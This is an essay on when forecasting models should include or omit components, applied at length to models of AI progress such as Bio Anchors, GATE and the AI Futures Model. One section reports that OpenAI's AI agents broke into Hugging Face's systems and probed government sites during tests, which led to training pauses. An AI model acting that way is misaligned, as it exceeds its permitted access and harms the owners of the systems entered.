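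Suppose y = bx + cz plus noise, and the estimate of c has standard error s. Dropping z reduces the forecasts' average squared error if c² is less than s². The same condition applies to the estimate of b. If z rises by d for each unit of x, dropping z shifts the estimate of b by cd, which adds c²d² to its average squared error, while keeping z adds d²s² to its variance. Both terms contain d², so it cancels.

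Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the utility would need about 2.8 times as many days of records before adding wind to the model helped.

In practice, the utility doesn't know that the true effect is 0.3. If it included wind whenever the estimated effect was larger in size than its standard error, it would do so about 40 per cent of the time, always with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Outside evidence would help more. If studies of similar towns gave the effect with a standard error of 0.1, including wind with that estimate would add a squared error of only 0.01.

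All this assumes that the future resembles the sample. Suppose the utility leaves out ten variables like wind, each with an effect of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.5, so that each fails the test on its own. The variables vary independently in the records. On a day when each is one unit from its average, in a random direction, leaving them out adds a squared error of 0.9 on average, and including them adds 2.5. But if something pushes all ten one unit in the direction that raises demand, the omitted effects add up to 3, for a squared error of 9. Including them still adds only 2.5 on average, so the fuller model is now the better choice.

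An effect can also change size. If the town replaces gas boilers with electric heating, the effect of wind on electricity use might rise from 0.3 to 1.5. At one metre per second, the squared error is then 2.25 for the model without wind and about 1.7 for the fuller model with the old estimate. The fuller model is more accurate, but both models forecast poorly.

### What comparisons of methods found

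Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. Across the 25 papers with usable figures, complex methods had 27 per cent more error on average.

These figures depend on an unusual definition of complexity. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. They circulated a draft and asked for contrary evidence, but did not count most of the studies people suggested because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. They also treat averaging several forecasts as simple, which other contributors to the same journal issue dispute, and the researchers who ran one neural-network study rejected Green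 and Armstrong's reading of its results. Green and Armstrong made the classifications themselves, though they published them, and they call their estimate crude.

Two of the review's examples come close to directly comparing models that have few components with models that have many. In one, a study of television audiences for sporting events, researchers had only 34 past events for estimating their models. A regression with one variable had 37 per cent less error than two regressions with more variables, as one might expect with so little data.

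In the second example, by contrast, adding variables made the forecasts more accurate. Andreas Graefe took all 27 variables from nine established models of US presidential elections and gave them equal weight. The resulting forecasts had 48 per cent less error than the typical original model and 29 per cent less than the best one. This was probably because nobody had to estimate a separate weight for each variable, though the modeller still has to know the direction of each variable's effect.

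Almost two-thirds of the 97 comparisons concern methods that forecast a series from its own past values, and the large competitions among them tested forecasts at most 18 months ahead. The comparisons are a good reason to start with a simple method when forecasting next year's sales, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to leave induced traffic out of a 30-year road appraisal.

### Why fuller models give wider ranges

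In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) measured complexity by a model's parts, using two counts they call *effective dimensions*. One is the number of parameters that noticeably affect the output, meaning those with a total Sobol index above 0.05. The other is the number of parameters in the largest interactions needed to explain 99 per cent of the output's variance, so it is two if pairs are enough.

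Adding uncertain quantities to a model can make its forecast less certain. Suppose a forecast is the product of independent quantities, each with a standard deviation equal to 20 per cent of its average. The forecast's standard deviation is then 20 per cent of its average with one quantity, 47 per cent with five, and 69 per cent with ten.

Puy and colleagues generated more than two million artificial models and found that the spread of results tended to grow with the number of parameters and the size of their interactions. They also examined a model of radioactive waste leaking from a store into a surrounding buffer, then into rock, and finally into drinking water. As they added each stage, the number of influential parameters rose from one to two, five and six. The uncertainty grew each time, most of all between the buffer and the rock. They suggest that regulators limit how much radioactivity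 leaves the buffer instead of the dose people receive. Regulators could forecast that quantity better, but they would still need some reason to believe that the limit keeps people safe.

The pattern has exceptions. Adding vaccination to a simple epidemic model raised its effective dimensions but hardly widened the range of its results. Puy and colleagues would therefore use the larger model to study vaccination and the smaller one to study only the course of infections.

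A forecast with a wider range is not necessarily less accurate. The study measures how much the results spread, not how close they come to the truth, so it covers only the variance half of the trade-off. If a modeller adds an uncertain response of traffic to the fixed-traffic road model, the forecast becomes less certain but much more accurate. Puy and colleagues give a similar warning about irrigation models. Two common equations for the water that a reference crop loses to the air can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. A model that uses only one of them gives a narrower range only because it leaves out the uncertainty about which is right.

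The Conversation's *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models*, an article about this research, puts the burden of proof on modellers who claim that more detail makes estimates more accurate. Green and Armstrong take much the same view. This seems a fair default for details whose effects nobody has measured. But when there is direct evidence of a strong feedback, as with induced traffic, leaving it out needs at least as much justification as adding detail does.

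### Forecasts for next week and next month

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of US deaths. Unlike the Scenario Modeling Hub, it asked for unconditional forecasts, though most teams' models still relied on assumptions about policy and behaviour. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks. These included a naive baseline, whose central forecast was always the latest week's number of deaths, and an ensemble that combined the eligible forecasts.

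The ensemble had 39 per cent less error than the baseline, the best result of all. Nine of the other models failed to beat the baseline. The results also depended on how far ahead the models looked:

| Forecast length | Baseline's average error score | Models with a lower score | Range of their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 11 | 24.9 to 34.3 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 19 | 39.9 to 65.2 |

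The best score was 30 per cent lower than the baseline's at one week and 43 per cent lower at four weeks. The larger improvement at four weeks is plausible because most people who will die next week have already caught the virus, so the latest count is a good guide. Over a month, new infections matter more, so a model of how they spread can help more.

But accuracy still fell as the forecasts got longer. Four-week forecasts had about 76 per cent more error than one-week forecasts. Few teams forecast further ahead, and Cramer and colleagues found no clear overall difference between 8 and 20 weeks. The two teams that made 20-week forecasts for every state had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at 20 weeks as at one week, mainly because their models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise.

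The comparison cannot show which components were worth including. Some of the most accurate models simulated how the disease spreads, while others mostly extended patterns in the data. Extra data, such as people's movements, did not guarantee accuracy. Only seven models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change, and an alarming forecast might cause such a change. To find out whether including behaviour helps, a team would have to run the same model with and without it, and the Hub did not collect such experiments.

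The ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75 per cent of the time. Averaging may therefore be a good choice for a forecaster who has both a simple and a fuller model.

### When different models agree

A forecaster could also keep several simple models and trust only the results they agree on. Levins (1966) defended this practice, known as *robustness analysis*, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He argued that if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of those simplifications.

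Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. Anything the models all imply must be true if at least one of them is true, but their agreement proves nothing if all of them are false or nobody knows whether any is true. For example, twenty versions of the fixed-traffic model with different congestion curves would all predict that new lanes shorten journeys, because they all assume that the amount of traffic stays the same.

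Weisberg (2005) argues in *Robustness Analysis* that finding agreement among models is only the first step. The modeller should then find the shared structure that produces the result, work out what it represents in the world, and test what would break the connection between that structure and the result.

Weisberg's example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. The valley from the earlier example has 200 prey and 40 predators. If the poison adds 0.1 to each species' yearly death rate, the prey settle at 300 and the predators at 25. The prey gain because their number depends on how fast the predators die. In a second model, which puts no limit on the prey's food, the average number of prey also rises from 200 to 300, while the average number of predators falls from 50 to 40. The two models' forecasts differ in many other ways, since the populations in the second cycle for ever.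 He also finds that prey gain relative to predators in a third model, where each predator can eat only so much.

He states the shared result as a conditional claim. Other things being equal, the pesticide leaves more prey and fewer predators if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey.

The version of the valley with territorial predators shows how this can fail. When c, the strength of the predators' fights, is 0.001 as before, the poison raises the number of prey from 238 to 324, but when c is 0.05, it lowers the number from 771 to 657. Stronger fights already keep the predators scarce, so losing a few more doesn't make up for the prey that the poison kills. The poison reduces the prey whenever c is greater than the hunting rate, 0.01.

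Weisberg concedes much of the objection, agreeing that robustness analysis does not itself confirm a result. In his view, any support comes from earlier evidence that equations of this kind can describe real populations, and the modeller still has to show that the shared structure exists in the system and that nothing overrides it. He adds that if a varied enough set of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. That seems too optimistic, since modellers often make the same simplifications for convenience. Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness provides any confirmation, as *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* describes.

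Weisberg's method is still useful for forecasts because it lets a reviewer identify what agreeing models share and check it against data. The twenty road models all assume that traffic stays fixed, and data from real roads contradict this. In his reply to Orzack and Sober, Levins described the aim as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". If a conclusion holds under several crude versions of an omitted part, a simple model may be enough to support it.

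### A rule for choosing

If the forecast is short-term and nothing is likely to change the system, the choice of model should be based on past accuracy. The forecaster should start with a naive baseline and add a component only if it reduces the error on held-back data at the required forecast length.

For longer forecasts, or when something will change, compare the error from leaving out a feedback with the error from estimating it badly. Leaving out a loop of strength L causes an error equal in size to L, as a share of the true response. If the standard error of L is s, including the loop typically causes an error of about s/(1 − L):

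| L | Standard error of L | Error if left out | Typical error if included |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 10% | 18% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| −9 | 3 | 900% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% or more |

A modeller can leave out the first loop but should include the next three, even though the evidence about their strength is poor. A strong negative loop is worth including even if its strength can only be estimated very roughly. In the last row, neither model gives a reliable number, which is a problem for models of AI progress whether they have 33 parameters or eight. In that case, the forecaster should run the fuller model across the plausible values of L and publish the whole range of results.

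The error from leaving out a feedback loop depends on how much of the loop has time to act within the forecast period. If a loop with a gain of −1 builds up evenly over ten years, leaving it out causes an error of roughly 10 per cent in a one-year forecast and 100 per cent in a ten-year forecast.

If a policy will act on the part that the simple model omits, the forecaster should add that part even when the simple model has an excellent record, because the record comes from before the policy. The forecaster should estimate how strongly the added part affects the rest of the system using evidence from places that have tried a similar policy. If no such evidence exists, the forecaster should run both models and rely only on conclusions that hold in both.

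## What models of AI progress have left out

Each of the best-known models of AI progress, whether simple or full, leaves out something that its authors or critics came to think mattered. This boundary chart compares five of them. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, not to train the finished system.

| Model | Training compute | Algorithmic progress | AI R&D automation | Experiment compute | Data | Hardware R&D | Wider economy | Deliberate slowdowns |
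|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Given | Given | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Given, as a price trend | Given, as a spending trend | Excluded |
| Davidson (2023) | Computed | Computed | Computed | Computed | Excluded | Computed | Computed | Excluded |
| GATE (2025) | Computed | Computed | Computed | Unclear | Excluded | Computed | Computed | Excluded |
| AI 2027 model (April 2025) | Given | Computed | Computed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
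| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Given | Computed | Computed | Given | Tied to algorithmic progress | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The newest model describes AI research in more detail than Davidson's does, but it leaves out the chip industry and the rest of the economy, both of which Davidson's model computes. The table's last column is the same in every row.

### A forecast for the 2050s

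In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report known as Bio Anchors, short for "biological anchors". It forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then asked when a company would be able to afford that much. Nobody knew the requirement, so she averaged several guesses taken from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. The median forecast was 2050 according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), or 2053 according to a retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

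Most forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than Cotra did. The retrospective traces the difference mainly to her underestimate of algorithmic progress, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from Epoch AI, a research institute. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, not 1.3 times as she had expected.

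A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 had to grow a trillionfold, in effective compute, to reach the requirement:

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 (Cotra's estimate) | 22 |
| 2.8 | 1.7 (her main source) | 18 |
| 2.8 | 3.0 (Epoch's figure) | 13 |
| 3.6 (Epoch's figure) | 3.0 (Epoch's figure) | 12 |

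Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years, whereas making the requirement a thousand times larger or smaller would move the first date by only about five. Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten, although critics had concentrated on the strange biological anchors.

The second row shows how the error arose. Cotra relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built, so she lowered the figure. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks.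 It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and fast at the frontier. Cotra should therefore have raised the figure, and lowering it accounted for about four of the nine years. The rest came from measuring progress on an easy task. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

### A wrong number or wrong equations?

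There is a good case that only the report's numbers were wrong. As it assumed, companies improved AI mostly by using more effective compute, which grew fairly steadily. The report left out AI R&D automation, but that had hardly begun to speed up research by 2025, so leaving it out cannot explain the error. Davidson's model also supports this reading, because it computes algorithmic progress from research effort and still badly underestimated that progress.

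New inputs alone moved Davidson's forecast about a decade earlier. His original date was 2040 according to AI Futures Project and 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. When Crox put Epoch's figures into the model, it predicted AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work) in 2030. AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new inputs don't fix the model's structure, so making the last tasks harder to automate would still make the first ones easier.

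Two early critics had more basic objections to Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, people would search for better ones and probably find them first. The forecast leaves out that response, much as Nordhaus complained that nobody in Forrester's world looks for a substitute when resources run short. Leaving it out can only make the forecast too late, since a second route to AI can't delay its arrival. So far the forecast does seem to have been too late, as Yudkowsky's argument implied, but because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected rather than because a new one appeared.

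The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was essentially one assumption, that Moore's law, the long trend towards more computing power on each chip, would continue. If computing power keeps growing, it will eventually pass any requirement. The retrospective answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out *when* the requirement is met is still useful. This seems right, but nostalgebraist had also noted briefly that the forecast depended on an algorithmic estimate with little research behind it. His general point, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, is stronger than his example of Moore's law.

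Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most useful criticism, which was that the model was overconfident because it gave quantities such as algorithmic efficiency single values instead of ranges. In the simplified calculation, letting algorithmic growth vary between 1.3 and 3 spreads the date over nine years. The published model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. So the central error was in a parameter, but the model's structure hid how much that parameter mattered.

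All these verdicts compare an old forecast with newer forecasts. Nobody has yet built the AI that Cotra forecast, and the newer forecasts share her main assumption that effective compute drives progress. If that assumption fails before AGI arrives, the retrospectives will need rewriting.

### GATE and the limits of its settings

Epoch AI's GATE, published in 2025, also starts from a compute requirement and, with its median parameters, predicts AGI in 2034. Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, praises how GATE models companies investing their earnings from automation in more chip factories. Greenblatt spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, so his criticisms are first impressions.

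His main objection is that GATE in effect ignores AI that works much faster or better than people. Such AI might speed up research or the building of chip factories far beyond what human workers could manage. He also found nothing about how companies divide their computing power between experiments, training and everyday use. But AI Futures Project describes both GATE and Davidson's model as including experiment compute. Both could be right if GATE includes it without treating the split as a separate choice. The chart has "unclear" in that cell because the question can only be settled by checking the model's equations.

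Greenblatt tried the online version and found that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He suspected that no choice of parameters would reproduce his view, though faults in the website left him unsure. Any reviewer can use the same test by trying to reproduce their own forecast with the sliders. If they succeed, the disagreement is about parameter values; otherwise it is probably about the equations, and the model's stated range doesn't include their view.

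### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model, which follows one leading AI company through three stages. The same formulas apply throughout, but different parts of them matter at each stage.

The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon the user thinks an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

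In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. This stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes human AI researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it outperforms the best people at nearly all mental tasks, and eventually approaches the limits of intelligence.

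Whether the third stage goes quickly depends on a race between two effects. Better AI has better research taste, but further improvements become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, and ignoring any final limits, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's median values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. If m were 0.35, b would be 0.93 and progress would keep accelerating. The loop is close to sustaining itself, which is where small errors affect the forecast most. Doublings speed up in 38 per cent of the simulations and slow down in the others.

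### Where five years came from

With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicts it in December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
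| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from diminishing returns, which the old model had unintentionally left out. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But if improvements get harder to find, and research effort normally doubles every two years, a single extra doubling of effort gives a burst of progress that fades. Software ends up two years ahead of its old path and stays there. In the old model, it would be six years ahead after six years, and its lead would keep growing.

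The rest of that delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it reaches the superhuman coder level. The old model estimated this help with a curve from present-day AI to the superhuman coder, and the curve rose too quickly. A bug in the code caused about half of the difference between the estimates. The other half came from a choice of curve that the authors now consider too optimistic.

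Experiment compute matters because faster coding does not make experiments run faster. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments. AI that codes ten times as fast would shorten the project to five and a half days, but a model that counts only labour would predict one day. Even instant coding would leave the five days of waiting. Researchers can change their plans to need fewer experiments, and the AI Futures Model allows for a little of this.

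The four figures are rough and might have been different if the authors had made the changes in another order, because the changes interact. For example, slower growth in computing power holds back progress more once experiments depend on computing power. But about three of the five years come from the equations and the code. The authors say that improvements to the modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

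The forecasters' own expectations changed less than the model's forecast did. When a version of the old model gave a median of December 2028, Lifland's personal median was already 2030. Several news outlets confused such figures, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says their reports contained substantial errors.

### Lifland's allowance for missing parts

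Lifland did not accept the new model's output either. With his parameters, its median date for an automated coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032. He gave two main reasons. First, the model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, but companies might run short of useful training material, especially if AI-generated data turn out to be a poor substitute. Second, the model probably had limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. He also moved the date by which he was 90 per cent confident that an automated coder would exist from 2062 to 2085.

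He adjusted in the opposite direction for the period after the first automated coder, raising the model's 43 per cent chance of superintelligence within three years of that point to 60 per cent. His main reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, so automating them hardly affects the date of the first automated coder, but it could matter a good deal in the years that follow.

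Each adjustment for data or hardware is for a specific missing component and has a direction, so other people can dispute it. The allowance for unknown mistakes is harder to defend, because an undiscovered mistake could also have made the new model's date too late. Lifland had also lengthened the old model's forecast to allow for unknown mistakes, and was glad he had, because 2030 later looked better to him than 2028. But the outcome was still unknown, so he was comparing one forecast with another. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, which suits an error of unknown direction better, although he too felt that caution was a reason to favour later dates.

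### The dates move back

The next revisions, in April 2026, shifted the forecasts back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 (slightly earlier than the December figure) to mid-2030. The main cause this time was evidence from new AI systems, which had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons. The two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

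Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, a judgement he made because a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If each doubling takes four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. He estimated that each doubling takes five months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. A doubling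 time of 3.5 months would move the date to near the end of 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only weak support for the dates, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also feed into the same model of AI research, so they would share any error in it.

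The August version also added the training run that a company needs before it can use its improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, then made rough allowances for parts that were still missing. To represent automated chip production, he randomly gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. To represent unknown delays that extra labour cannot shorten, he gave each simulation a 25 per cent chance of a takeoff lasting at least six months. These are very crude add-back tests, but readers can see his assumptions and try other numbers.

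### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, a leading AI company. The study estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

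They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to his comments in *Quickly, There's No Time* by Zvi, a writer who follows AI closely. Zvi puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 at somewhat under half.

This was a rare real test of the model, and the model did badly. Someone who had been 80 per cent confident in its equations, and who thought the alternatives made such a speed-up 40 per cent likely, should now be about 29 per cent confident in the equations. This assumes METR's estimate is right, which is uncertain. Greenblatt's forecast was also too low. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

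One of the new forecasts uses only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Their median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, but the date is later if they must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. If a model gives an event a 4 per cent chance, only 400 of 10,000 simulations will match it, and those may match for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues therefore compared the result with several simple extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also looked for the reason the model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. Until that reason is known, it is hard to know whether the matching simulations are a good guide to later progress.

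Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 story with events. They estimated that measured progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Yet Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up of research due to AI five months ahead of the story. The two findings are compatible because the first averages many quantities, such as benchmark scores, while the second concerns only how much AI is helping research. They show that a model can overestimate the pace of progress on most measures while underestimating it on the one that drives its later stages.

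### Was it the AI or the computers?

The evidence behind METR's estimate is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, saying the information could help competitors. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

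Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute may explain much of the acceleration. METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute was not a major cause, but had not ruled out experiment compute. A model of Greenblatt's implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. To explain a doubling, everything else would still have to make progress about 1.6 times as fast, so Tadepalli's case also depends on AI giving researchers less help than they report.

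Tadepalli has some evidence for this. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. In a survey at OpenAI, researchers' answers implied a factor of about 1.3. He calculates that this would make overall progress at most 1.12 times as fast. With the extra experiment compute included, the figure is about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range. He expects AI's true contribution to be only slightly higher than this.

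He also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If so, part of the growth in experiment compute is an indirect effect of AI progress. The AI Futures Model includes experiment compute but treats it as a fixed share of a given supply, so AI progress can't affect it in the model.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts in nearly everything. In the model, the second follows from further progress in the first. He points out that many sceptics dispute this step, because AI may need slow-to-collect data from other fields. METR's study covered only AI research, so it doesn't bear on that dispute. The modellers describe their own translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, which makes data one of the most important gaps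 in the chart.

Benchmark results also differ from performance in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates based on METR's time horizons with figures from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI can complete real research tasks with 80 per cent success when they are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after he corrects for unclear or impossible tasks) and 9 minutes long at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference is due to definitions, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark-based estimates are three or four times too long.

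Naam finds that the gap is growing. OpenAI's real task lengths rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by requiring a longer benchmark horizon. A factor of 33, for example, is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four. But no fixed correction will work if the gap keeps growing. The August change to coding uplift avoids some of this problem, although it relies on people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

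### As fast as is feasible

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The next month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had stopped training again and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

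None of the five models includes anything that could produce these pauses. A two-week delay at one company hardly matters to a forecast several years ahead, especially if its rivals carry on. But the pauses were reactions to what capable AI had done, so they may become longer or more frequent as AI improves. If each doubling of the time horizon takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. Adding a one-month pause after each doubling makes the total 50 months. If the first pause lasts one month and each later pause is a month longer than the last, the total is 95 months. Nobody knows whether companies and governments will react that strongly, and fear of losing to a competitor could keep pauses short. Even so, these reactions are a negative feedback, and leaving them out makes forecast dates too early.

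The AI Futures Project handles slowdowns such as government intervention by making its forecasts conditional. It explained in August that they are for a world in which progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Comparisons between its earlier and later medians are therefore slightly unfair.

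These forecasts are therefore projections, and the chance that something actually happens can be much lower. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher is technically feasible by some date. Suppose also that people would slow progress enough to miss the date in 40 per cent of the futures where it is feasible, and would slow progress in 10 per cent of the others. The conditional forecast is 50 per cent, but the chance that the system arrives by then is 30 per cent. A reader who learns that nobody slowed progress should raise that figure to 40 per cent rather than 50, because slowdowns are more common when AI is advancing quickly, so their absence suggests slower progress.

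Lifland and colleagues also do not claim that the fastest feasible progress is likely or desirable. They call for an urgent pause in the same post where they predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If people follow that advice, the system will not arrive by then, but that will not show that the forecast was wrong.

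## A worked assessment of an eight-parameter model of AI research automation

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model small enough to check by hand. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* forecasts when AI will be able to do 99 per cent of AI research and development work. It gives the median date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it, describes its parameter values as educated guesses, and says he does not put much weight on the exact dates.

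Kwa wanted a simpler model than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of them sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value. He would rather measure AI's uplift to researchers directly, so his model leaves time horizons out. The uncertainty remains, because some other assumption now has to determine how quickly better AI turns into automated work.

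### The two equations

The model computes S, the efficiency of AI software, and f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

S′ = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v[ln(CS) − ln E]))

S′ is the rate at which S increases, and CS is the effective compute of the best AI. These are the other symbols and Kwa's values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Human researchers | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
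| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| α | Returns to extra labour | α/(α + ζ) is 0.12 to 0.35 |
| ζ | Returns to extra compute | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly software improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How quickly better AI automates more tasks | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f, which is 25% to 50% in January 2026 |

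In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it can do 99 per cent, each gets 100 times as much. The model calculates research production by raising labour and compute each to a power and multiplying the results, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. If research production stayed constant, software would improve more and more slowly, because β is positive.

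The second equation is an S-shaped *logistic* curve. It is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the automated share divided by the rest:

f/(1 − f) = (CS/E)^v.

### What the note leaves out

Kwa lists most of the important omissions himself, and most of them make the forecast too late:

| Omission or simplification | Likely effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|
| Research taste as a separate skill | Too late |
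| Feedback through the wider economy | Too late |
| AI that eventually does every task | Too late |
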